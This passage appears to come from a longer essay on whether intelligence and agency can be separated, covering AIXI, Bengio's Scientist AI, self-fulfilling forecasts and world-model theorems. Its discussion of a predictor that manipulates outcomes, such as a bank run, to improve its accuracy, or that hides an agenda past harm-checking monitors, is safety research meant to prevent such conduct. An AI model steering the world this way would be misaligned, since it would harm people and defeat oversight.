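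### An ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, worked out in the 1960s how an ideal predictor would continue a sequence. Suppose the data so far are a string of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that would print that string and then carry on. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data came from. Shorter programs count for more, and programs that don't reproduce the data count for nothing. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the total weight of a string x as

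$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program p that makes a universal computer U print something beginning with x. A program's length in bits is ℓ(p), and each extra bit halves its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the string with a 1 added, divided by the weight of the string so far.

Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other is 13 bits long and prints 0 next. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If the next bit is 0, the predictor discards the shorter program and uses the longer one.

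Solomonoff proved that these forecasts approach the true probabilities, as long as some program can compute the true ones. The expected total of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the process behind the data, plus a constant. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 350 plus the constant, even after a trillion predictions. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, so Solomonoff induction is a theoretical standard that real predictors can only approximate.

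This predictor would learn about as much from its data as anything could, but its formula contains no goal, reward or action. Its predictions do not affect how the string continues.

### What remains of an ideal agent

AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, adds choice to Solomonoff's predictor. It works in cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line, to which labels are added here:

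$$a_k := \underbrace{\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}}_{\text{chooses}}\ \underbrace{[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]}_{\text{values}}\ \underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{predicts}}$$

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and k is the current cycle and m the last one. Each q is a program that represents a possible world. Given a series of actions, it returns a series of observations and rewards.

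The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The part marked "predicts" adds up the weights of all programs that fit AIXI's history so far and would produce a particular future if AIXI took particular actions. This is Solomonoff's sum with actions added as conditions. The square brackets add up the rewards in that future. The part marked "chooses" averages this total over the possible futures and, at every step, picks the action with the highest average.

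Deleting the brackets and every "max" leaves the sum on the right unchanged, and it still gives the probability of any series of observations after any series of actions. Someone could use it to predict what would happen if a central bank raised interest rates, and the forecast would be the same as AIXI's own from the same history. The rewards can stay in as numbers to predict, and only the instruction to maximize them is gone.

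The "max" can't work without a predictor, because it would have nothing to compare. Choosing is also a harder problem than predicting. In 2003 Hutter pointed out that active problems such as playing games don't reduce to induction, and that no active agent can have a guarantee as strong as the bounds on a predictor's errors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen set of starting weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. For example, if the weights make AIXI wrongly predict with near certainty that an action would be disastrous, it may never try the action and so never correct the error.

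Hutter's proof that the predictor's forecasts converge has a related limit. It treats the actions as "pure spectators", so it holds no matter who picks them or why, but it covers only the actions that somebody actually takes.

Knowledge and choice are harder to separate in some ideal agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes one called AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward each action will bring, without modeling the world. If AIQI stopped picking the best action, it would still be a predictor, but it would predict only rewards, so its knowledge would depend on what somebody had decided to reward.

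AIXI therefore shows that intelligence and agency are separable in principle, because a system with unlimited computing power could have the best possible knowledge of the world and no agency. It doesn't show that a finite machine could get that knowledge in the same way.

### The same forecast, different choices

A medical example shows why a forecast alone doesn't determine a choice. Drug A gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of recovery and a 10 per cent chance of nerve damage. Drug B gives a 70 per cent chance of recovery and no nerve damage. If recovery is worth 100 points to the patient and nerve damage −50, drug A scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 75 and drug B scores 70, so the patient should take A. For a violinist, nerve damage might be worth −200. Drug A then scores 60, and B is the better choice.

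| Value of nerve damage | Drug A | Drug B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 75 | 70 | A |
| −100 | 70 | 70 | Neither |
| −200 | 60 | 70 | B |

The forecast is the same in every row. Producing it might take deep knowledge of biochemistry, and a better predictor might give a more accurate figure than "80 per cent" for this patient. But no choice follows from any of these figures without values placed on recovery and nerve damage.

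A very good predictor might also forecast the patient's values, such as that this patient, after a long talk with a doctor, would rate nerve damage at −200. But that forecast is one more fact about the world, and it leads to a choice only if someone decides that the patient's ratings should determine the choice. Someone also had to ask about recovery and nerve damage instead of the price of the drugs. People usually need values to decide which questions to ask, even if a predictor doesn't need them to answer.

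### Predictors that people have built

AlphaFold is the best-known engineered example. Its developers trained it to match protein shapes already found by experiment, and it scores the likely accuracy of each part of its prediction. A researcher looking for a cure and one looking for a poison would get the same shape for the same protein. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientific progress doesn't necessarily require agents. But AlphaFold performs only one kind of task, so it is evidence about narrow ability, not general intelligence.

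Language models are much broader. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining as a finite approximation of the universal predictor, and say the approximation improves with scale. They add that designers could in principle shift most of AIXI's difficult work to its predictor, and that the AIXI recipe would then add explicit planning and decision-making on top.

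Barak's 2023 forklift essay makes a similar argument about GPT models. Almost any problem with a digital question and answer amounts to continuing a sequence. For instance, a good enough predictor could write the next physics paper if given all of last year's. Barak argues that as the models get better at continuing sequences, they become more intelligent without becoming agents. In a reply to readers, he estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5 had gone into the non-agentic predictor, and that only a light "adapter" turned it into a chatbot.

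That estimate no longer describes the leading models. It was about right for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. All the training after pretraining took about 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million hours of chip time, or 0.2 per cent. A year later, DeepSeek reported that this later training, mostly reinforcement learning, had used more than 10 per cent as much computation as pretraining for its V3.2 model. The American company xAI had already announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. If the two stages used equal amounts of computation, the predictor's share of the total would be about half.

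A training stage's share of the computation can differ from its contribution to a model's intelligence. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every word, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before it gets a single score. Barak also pointed out that a model can't make trillions of adjustments if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. Most of what a model knows about chemistry or history probably still comes from prediction. But companies pay for reinforcement learning because it makes models much better at hard mathematics and programming, which are central examples of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far this training teaches models to make decisions implicitly. The forklift comparison still fits a pretrained model well, but it fits the products people now use less closely.

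### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would keep the predictor and drop the reinforcement learning. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two components. A world model generates theories about what causes what and gives each a probability, which is higher the better the theory fits the data and the shorter it is, as in Solomonoff induction. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one of them implies that a drug damages the liver, the machine should report a substantial risk instead of relying on one theory.

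The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system has no room to favour an outcome. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no preferences, but that it would have one if its training counted a certain class twice.

The drug example shows how such a preference could change people's decisions. Suppose training penalises a forecaster twice as heavily for missing nerve damage as for a false alarm. Under the usual scoring rule, its best answer for the risk of nerve damage from drug A is then about 18 per cent instead of the true 10. A patient who values nerve damage at −60 should choose A, which scores 74 points to B's 70. With the inflated figure, A appears to score only 69, so the patient takes B, even though the forecaster recommended neither drug.

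Bengio and colleagues add several safeguards against hidden agency of this kind:

- Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the system's internal settings, so nothing that happens in the world as a result of an answer can reinforce that answer.
- Users must avoid questions with contradictory assumptions, because any answer to them would count as correct and the system could pick whichever one it liked.
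- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a plan.
- A separate copy of the system estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.
- Theories with a hidden agenda should need extra bits to describe, and so lose probability.

The last of these is the weakest, because it assumes that an agenda always makes a theory longer or less accurate. Bengio and colleagues themselves say it needs more research.

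LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific direction follows Bengio's proposals, is developing the system. Its main theoretical work so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), explains more precisely how to train such a predictor and why it should be safe.

An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, including their boasts and lies. One change in the new design would be to rewrite most sources in the data as reports of what someone said. A sentence in an advertisement would become "the manufacturer claimed that the product is safe", which is true even if the product is unsafe. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the predictor then has to assess separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe. It would likewise treat statements of people's goals as facts to explain rather than examples to copy.

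Another requirement is what the 2026 paper calls consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, including the publication of its own answers. But they must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. Even a company that tried two versions on customers and kept the one with the better results would break this rule.

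The paper gives an example of what the rule prevents. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that treats the two directions alike can't use its forecasts to steer the number to 7 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −7. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on such symmetries, and the paper doesn't establish how many of them real situations have.

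Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of predictors that would be dangerous among those with random initial settings and about the same training error. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

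This number is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, the errors could easily have a common cause. A single false assumption in a predictor, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might produce all 10,000 errors together, and the share would then be closer to 1 per cent. Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but a failed search wouldn't prove that R is small.

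The paper lists requirements for the software that would rewrite the data, but it doesn't supply a finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work. Thirteen days after the paper came out, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The published case for Scientist AI consists of a detailed design and a conditional proof. It doesn't yet include a general-purpose system that matches leading models, so it doesn't prove that intelligence and agency are separable in practice.

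### Choosing what to think about

Solomonoff's predictor considers every program, so it never has to choose which ones to consider. A real predictor has limited time. If someone asks it whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it can't check every possible proof, so it has to choose which lines of argument to follow. If it chooses them because they are likely to lead to an accurate answer, it is doing something very like pursuing a goal.

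In the 2026 design, a part called the Explainer does this job. It proposes statements that might be relevant to the question, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Training favours statements that improve the final forecast. Scientist AI would therefore make choices, but only about which statements to consider when answering someone else's question. Those choices are not yet agency if agency is defined as goal-directed action on the world.

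Keeping the choices that narrow is difficult. A system free to choose how to improve an answer might do better by running an experiment or getting more computers than by thinking for longer. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency that creative thought requires into ordinary code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. It is an open question whether a system with these restrictions could do original research as well as one without them.

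In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used the board game Go to show how much a system can learn from a small world model, but their example also suggests that the restrictions could make a system less capable. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human by generating its own games from those rules. It learned from those games by choosing moves in order to win, though its actions affected only a simulated board.

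### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the world when people read it. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast of that chance is low. If the forecast is high, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent would then both be correct. Accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish, so a system that merely predicts would in effect be choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

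Training that rewarded the accuracy of published forecasts would make this worse, because it would favour the forecast that ruins the bank. The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for a forecast of 5 per cent, but only about 0.01 for a forecast of 99 per cent, because publishing that forecast makes the bank's failure almost certain. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable.

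Their first solution was to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. That question has one correct answer, which is 5 per cent in this example if silence has the same effect as a low forecast. But it's the wrong question for a regulator who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is announced.

The 2026 design handles that case by treating publication as an action. The predictor estimates what would happen if someone published 5 per cent, and what would happen if someone published 99 per cent. These are separate questions, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between the answers. The surrounding software chooses which forecast to publish, using rules that people have written and can check, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that this moves the problem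 of having several correct forecasts from the predictor to the software around it, and proposes a way to break the tie that leaves no discretion.

This answer keeps the choice out of the predictor but not out of the whole system. Probably nothing could remove it entirely, since staying silent also affects the bank. Something has to decide what to publish, but it can be a person or a simple rule instead of the part with the most knowledge.

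### Asking for a plan

A predictor with no goals can still produce the plan of someone who has them. Suppose that 99 per cent of people who try to raise a million pounds in a week use honest methods, which work 1 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent commit fraud, which works 90 per cent of the time. If a user asks what a typical person would try, an accurate predictor will almost always describe something honest. If the user asks what a person who succeeded did, it will describe fraud nearly half the time, because out of every 10,000 people who try, 99 succeed honestly and 90 succeed by fraud.

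The selection for fraud comes from the word "succeeded" in the question, not from any preference in the predictor for fraud or even money. It gets stronger as the goal gets harder. If honest methods worked only one time in 1,000, about 90 per cent of the successful plans would be fraudulent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of reward maximisation in this way, even though the system has no reward.

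The objection shows that a plan can be dangerous even if the system that produced it has no goals of its own, especially if a scaffold carries it out. It doesn't show that the predictor is an agent. The user supplied the goal, as the patient supplied the values in the drug example, and the predictor would describe a plan for the opposite goal just as readily.

LawZero's answer is to use the predictor to check plans as well as produce them. For example, if an AI agent proposes a software change, the predictor first estimates the probability that the change will do harm, and the surrounding system blocks it if the risk is too high. This depends on the operator leaving the check in place. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of agents built on top of one.

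## Must a system act on the world to become intelligent?

An ideal predictor can know as much as an ideal agent, but it has unlimited computing power and never has to find its own data. A real machine learns from limited experience, and it might learn much more if it could choose that experience by acting. A machine without agency would always lack any knowledge that comes only through action.

### Learning by acting

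Chai and Railton argue that agency is central to how AI systems become more intelligent, not just an extra that lets them do more. Every action is also an experiment, because its outcome can show that the agent's picture of the world is wrong.

Chai and Railton also argue that intelligence and agency evolved together, but evidence from animals can't settle the question for machines. Their main machine example is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Its developers said it played better as they removed human input, and it made entirely new moves. Chai and Railton conclude that the more freely the program could act within the game, the more feedback it received and the more deeply it could learn.

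AlphaZero is good evidence that practice can beat imitation, but weaker evidence that intelligence requires action. AlphaGo also practised against itself, so comparing the two programs shows the effect of removing human games, not the effect of adding action. The practice was also unusually easy to arrange, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, and nobody has such rules for a system like the immune system.

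In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost every situation. By that definition, a machine without agency can't have general intelligence, whatever it knows. Minai also argues on practical grounds that even a robot waiter will meet situations nobody planned for, so it has to set its own sub-goals and motivate itself. That is plausible for a waiter, whose job is to act, but it doesn't follow that a machine built to answer questions needs the same qualities.

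### Seeing and doing

In *Free Agents*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues that passive systems would lack knowledge of what causes what. If one event regularly precedes another, Mitchell argues, the only way to know that the first causes the second is to prevent the first and see whether the second still happens. Mitchell concludes that artificial general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency". The machine wouldn't necessarily need a robot body, since it could act inside a simulation.

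Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people exercise regularly. Of the 500 who exercise, 400 take a vitamin pill, and of the 500 who don't, 100 take it. The pill has no effect on heart disease. The disease affects 10 per cent of the people who exercise and 30 per cent of those who don't, whether or not they take the pill.

An observer knows who took the pill and who became ill, but not who exercised. Among the 500 people who took the pill, 40 exercisers and 30 non-exercisers became ill, which is 14 per cent. Among the other 500, 10 exercisers and 120 non-exercisers became ill, which is 26 per cent. To the observer, the pill seems to cut the risk almost in half.

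An experimenter instead tosses a coin to decide who takes the pill. Each group then contains about 250 people who exercise and 250 who don't, so about 25 + 75 = 100 people in each group become ill.

| | Heart disease with the pill | Heart disease without the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 14% | 26% |
| A coin decides | 20% | 20% |

Researchers write the observer's figure as P(disease | pill) = 0.14 and the experimenter's as P(disease | do(pill)) = 0.20. The "do" means that somebody assigned the pill, which breaks the link between taking it and exercising.

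The observer's figure of 14 per cent is the right forecast for a person who has chosen to take the pill, and an insurance company could rely on it. But it is the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to start taking the pill, and watching a million more people would not correct it. Mitchell is therefore right that passive observation has a limit, though "the only way" is too strong. An observer who also recorded exercise would see that 10 per cent of exercisers became ill whether or not they took the pill, but it is hard to know which hidden causes to record.

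### Why a robust system needs a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any system that keeps making good decisions when circumstances change must have learned what causes what. One example in the paper is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused side effects, so the doctor's old rules of thumb may fail. If the doctor knows about the treatment and makes good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

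The theorem concerns a system that makes one decision and has a known measure of success. The environment changes through interventions on parts of it, and the system knows which intervention has happened. Suppose the system makes the best possible decision after every intervention of a certain simple kind, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Then, in almost all environments, an investigator could work out the causes of success from the decisions alone, by gradually varying the mixture and noting where the best decision changes. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the investigator gets an approximate causal model, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

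This supports Mitchell less than it first appears to, because the theorem uses "decision" in such a weak sense that a program that only estimates each patient's risk would count as making decisions. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines success. This assumption holds for prediction and classification but not for tasks such as steering a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result.

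The theorem therefore links causal knowledge to robustness rather than to action. A pure predictor would also need a causal model to stay accurate on the new ward, and the proof doesn't rule out its having one. Whether it can learn one depends on its training data. If the data fit several causal explanations equally well, as the observer's data about the pill do, the system can't learn which is right without further assumptions.

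### Competent agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its actions affect its world.

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such series. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

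The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ (delta) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be an estimate of it worked out from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues proved that, for any n above 1,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

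An investigator can get this estimate without looking inside the agent by giving it a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot can either turn left first and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then succeed if it opens more than k times.

When k is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times in ten tries, so a good robot turns right. When k is 7, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot turns left. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the door opens with a probability of about 0.7. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the investigator can build a complete model of the robot's world.

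Longer goals give better estimates. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each push. The formula gives these limits on the error for the door:

| Pushes | Depth of the goal | Largest error if the robot achieves 90% of the best possible success rate | Largest error if it achieves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
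| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The limit shrinks with the square root of the depth, so making goals 100 times as long reduces it to about a tenth. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough and it does a tenth as well as possible.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. If the robot's only goal is to be through the door after its next action, it only needs to know that pushing works better than kicking. It would behave the same way whether the chances were 90 and 10 per cent or 51 and 49 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices for every goal of this kind reveal nothing definite about any of the probabilities.

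An agent with a single long-term goal may also need only a partial model of the world. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about...* considers an agent that maximises one ordinary reward. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, its best policy contains about 46 bits of information about the world (20 × log₂ 5), although a full description consists of 2,000 probabilities. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is strong because it uses much more unusual goals, which require the agent to return to the same place and repeat the same action many times. A sponge larva, which has a few simple goals, could manage with very little knowledge.

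Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents in a random world of that size. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the estimated probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment tested the extraction method, not whether other kinds of agent form models. The agents had learned those models from random actions, so something had to act to produce the data, but the actions didn't need to serve a goal.

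Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their world, and requires success at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance. It also shows that an agent's behaviour can reveal what would happen if it took an action, but generally not what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently.

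All of these theorems show that an agent that is good at many long tasks has a world model. They don't imply that everything with a world model is an agent, just as many people who know London's streets don't drive taxis, though every good London taxi driver knows them. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

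The extraction method even partly supports separability, since it turns an agent into a list of probabilities that has no goals. Making such a list for the real world would take impossibly many questions, but engineers can build a world model directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a digital environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its developers tested it both as a separate simulator for an agent and as part of a single model that also makes the decisions.

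### Other people's experiments

The simplest reply to Mitchell is that a learner can learn from other people's experiments. Someone who reads the results of the pill trial learns that the pill is useless just as surely as the person who tossed the coin. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that language models learn from text full of such results. Scientists describe their experiments, and programmers describe what happened when they changed a line of code, so a model that only reads this text is still learning from records of interventions.

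Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a system could learn how to experiment without acting during its training. They created small worlds with five variables, A to E, and varied the causal links between them from world to world. In each world, an expert program first set every variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learning system was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

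The researchers kept any link from D to E, even an indirect one, out of the training data. In the test worlds, where the system could act for the first time, the strongest influence on E came through D. To do well, the system had to discover this from its own experiments and then use it.

The system earned close to the highest possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices much better than four simpler strategies did, including one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value earlier and two that relied on correlations. In another version with ten variables, only five of which mattered each time, the system limited its experiments to those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

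The team then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each round, one of the objects' features (colour, shape or texture) determined which choice was right, and the model could experiment to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could still identify the third feature when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

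These results count against the claim that a system must act to learn how to investigate causes. They support a narrower version of Mitchell's view, because the trained system still had to intervene in each new world to find out how it worked. In a follow-up test, observation alone wasn't enough. The expert also had to act to produce the training data. Lampinen and colleagues add that their worlds were small and simple, and that active learning is often faster or more effective for people, animals and machines.

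Text is a limited record of experiments. It contains no results from experiments nobody has done, and people publish successes more readily than failures. It also mixes reports of good trials with newspaper stories based on figures like the observer's 14 per cent, and a model has to tell the two apart, much as a human reader does.

### What practice has added since 2024

Since 2024, developers have greatly improved language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In the standard method, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program gives it 1 point if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's central role in systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1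 partly to this automatic checking, which removes the need for human ratings.

DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and didn't grade the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model still developed habits of checking and reconsidering its work. The model also did better on complex problems than comparable models that had only imitated examples. This seems to support Chai and Railton, since the model improved by trying things and getting feedback.

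Researchers disagree about whether this practice creates new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models can already backtrack and check their work after pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a finding that much of the improvement appears without that further training if the answer begins with a suitable cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3.

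Researchers can also investigate this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study which found that standard reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but doesn't increase the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduces it. For example, a model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60 per cent, but the model could already find the solution. If the model never solves a problem, training has no success to reinforce. The 2026 paper proposes a curriculum to get around this difficulty.

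The difference between using an old ability more reliably and gaining a new one can be small in practice. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof on about 1 per cent of attempts. If practice raises its reliability to 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 67 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but now it can usually complete a proof that it almost always failed before.

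These gains show that predicting human text isn't the best way to learn everything, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence requires agency. When a model practises mathematics, the correct solutions are already fixed, and its answers change only its score and later training. It learns which of its own lines of reasoning tend to work, whereas Mitchell's argument requires discovering causes by intervening in the world.

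"Training by trial" is therefore a better description of this practice than "agency". The model produces varied attempts, and an outside procedure strengthens the successful ones. The trained model may still choose to check a step because doing so helps it solve the problem, but that choice concerns only its own reasoning. When the model practises by running programs or operating a computer, it is acting, even in a closed test environment, because its outputs change that environment and affect what it sees next.

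### Acting in training and acting afterwards

Whether a system had to act in order to learn is a separate question from whether it is an agent once it has learned. Examples exist of all four combinations:

| | The finished system acts | The finished system only answers |
|---|---|---|
| It acted during training | AlphaZero playing Go | AlphaZero's network estimating who is winning |
| It did not act during training | The system that learned from an expert's experiments | AlphaFold |

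AlphaZero appears twice because its developers could stop the training and use the network only to judge positions. The network would keep the knowledge it had gained from millions of games but would no longer choose moves. People with severe loss of drive after a brain injury are a partial parallel, since they can keep much of the intelligence they built up during active lives.

A developer can also use a model that has learned by acting to train one that has never acted. In a common technique called distillation, the developer records the first model's successful solutions and trains the second model to predict them. The second model gains much of the first one's skill without any trial and error of its own. Learning by trial and error might make a model more inclined to pursue goals, but the need for practice doesn't by itself show that the finished model must pursue them.

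The best remaining argument for coupling intelligence with agency is that scientists keep finding questions that no existing experiment answers, so somebody has to keep intervening in the world after training ends. A machine could leave that to people by proposing experiments, waiting for the results and revising its theories, though it would probably learn more slowly than a machine that ran its own laboratory.

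## Does a machine need a purpose-built mechanism to become an agent?

A machine that answers questions and leaves the experiments to people might turn into an agent even if nobody set out to build one. How likely this is depends on where agency comes from. If agency needs a special component, developers can avoid it by leaving that component out. If ordinary training, or a few lines of software around a trained model, can produce it, avoiding it takes much more care.

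### Could a chess program come to want something else?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a system like AlphaZero could never become a general agent by improving itself. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Better beliefs make a desire easier to satisfy but don't supply one. In this account, a system desires an outcome if it tends to do whatever it believes will bring that outcome about, even if it feels nothing.

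Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that notices some salad forms a desire to eat it, and in another situation its hunger would lead to a different desire. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can guide it only at the board. A program that wanted to win chess matches in general would try to persuade people to play against it.

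Their argument has four steps:

1. The world can correct a belief but not a desire. Looking out of the window can show people that it's raining, but it can't make them want rain.
2. A system therefore gets new desires only from desires it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire that comes from another desire is never more productive than its source. Wanting to win at chess can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to want paperclips.
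4. A general agent needs productive desires. AlphaZero has none, so no amount of extra skill at chess will turn it into one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that intelligence and agency are different but rejected this argument. One of his objections was to how Jebari and Lundborg use the word "superintelligent", which they apply to any machine that beats all humans at satisfying its own desires, however narrow. Ngo pointed out that a rock would be superintelligent by that standard if it had the goal of behaving like a rock.

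Ngo's more serious objection is to step 2. If desires come only from earlier desires, it's hard to see how a system gets its first one. A network that learns to play the video game StarCraft starts with random settings and no desires. By the end of training it wants to win, at least in the sense that AlphaZero wants to win at chess. The training algorithm produced that desire by adjusting the network's settings, and a more varied training environment might produce a broader desire in the same way.

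Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which their argument allows. But one could equally count the network and its training algorithm as one system, in which case the desire arose inside it. Jebari and Lundborg set out to refute Bostrom's scenario of spontaneous agency. Ngo noted that Bostrom had in mind this kind of process, in which a powerful search finds an agent among its candidates.

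Jebari and Lundborg also concede a good deal in discussing natural selection, which gave animals productive desires without a designer. They reply that this took billions of years, and that evolution inside a computer is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it. Modern training is much faster because the algorithm calculates which way to adjust each setting instead of relying on chance mutations. Their argument does hold for a finished AlphaZero with frozen settings, which won't develop a desire for paperclips if it gets more time to compute chess moves. But it doesn't show that someone has to design a productive desire on purpose.

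Jebari and Lundborg also consider a machine that is a general agent from the start. "Iron Ore AI" has the broad desire to make pig iron from iron ore but too little intelligence to do much about it. Its makers take it for a specialised tool until it learns how much ore lies under people's houses. Jebari and Lundborg think that only someone who wanted a general agent would build such a machine. This was easier to believe in 2020 than it is today, when people give AI agents instructions as broad as "produce pig iron". A user can now give a machine a productive desire just by typing a sentence.

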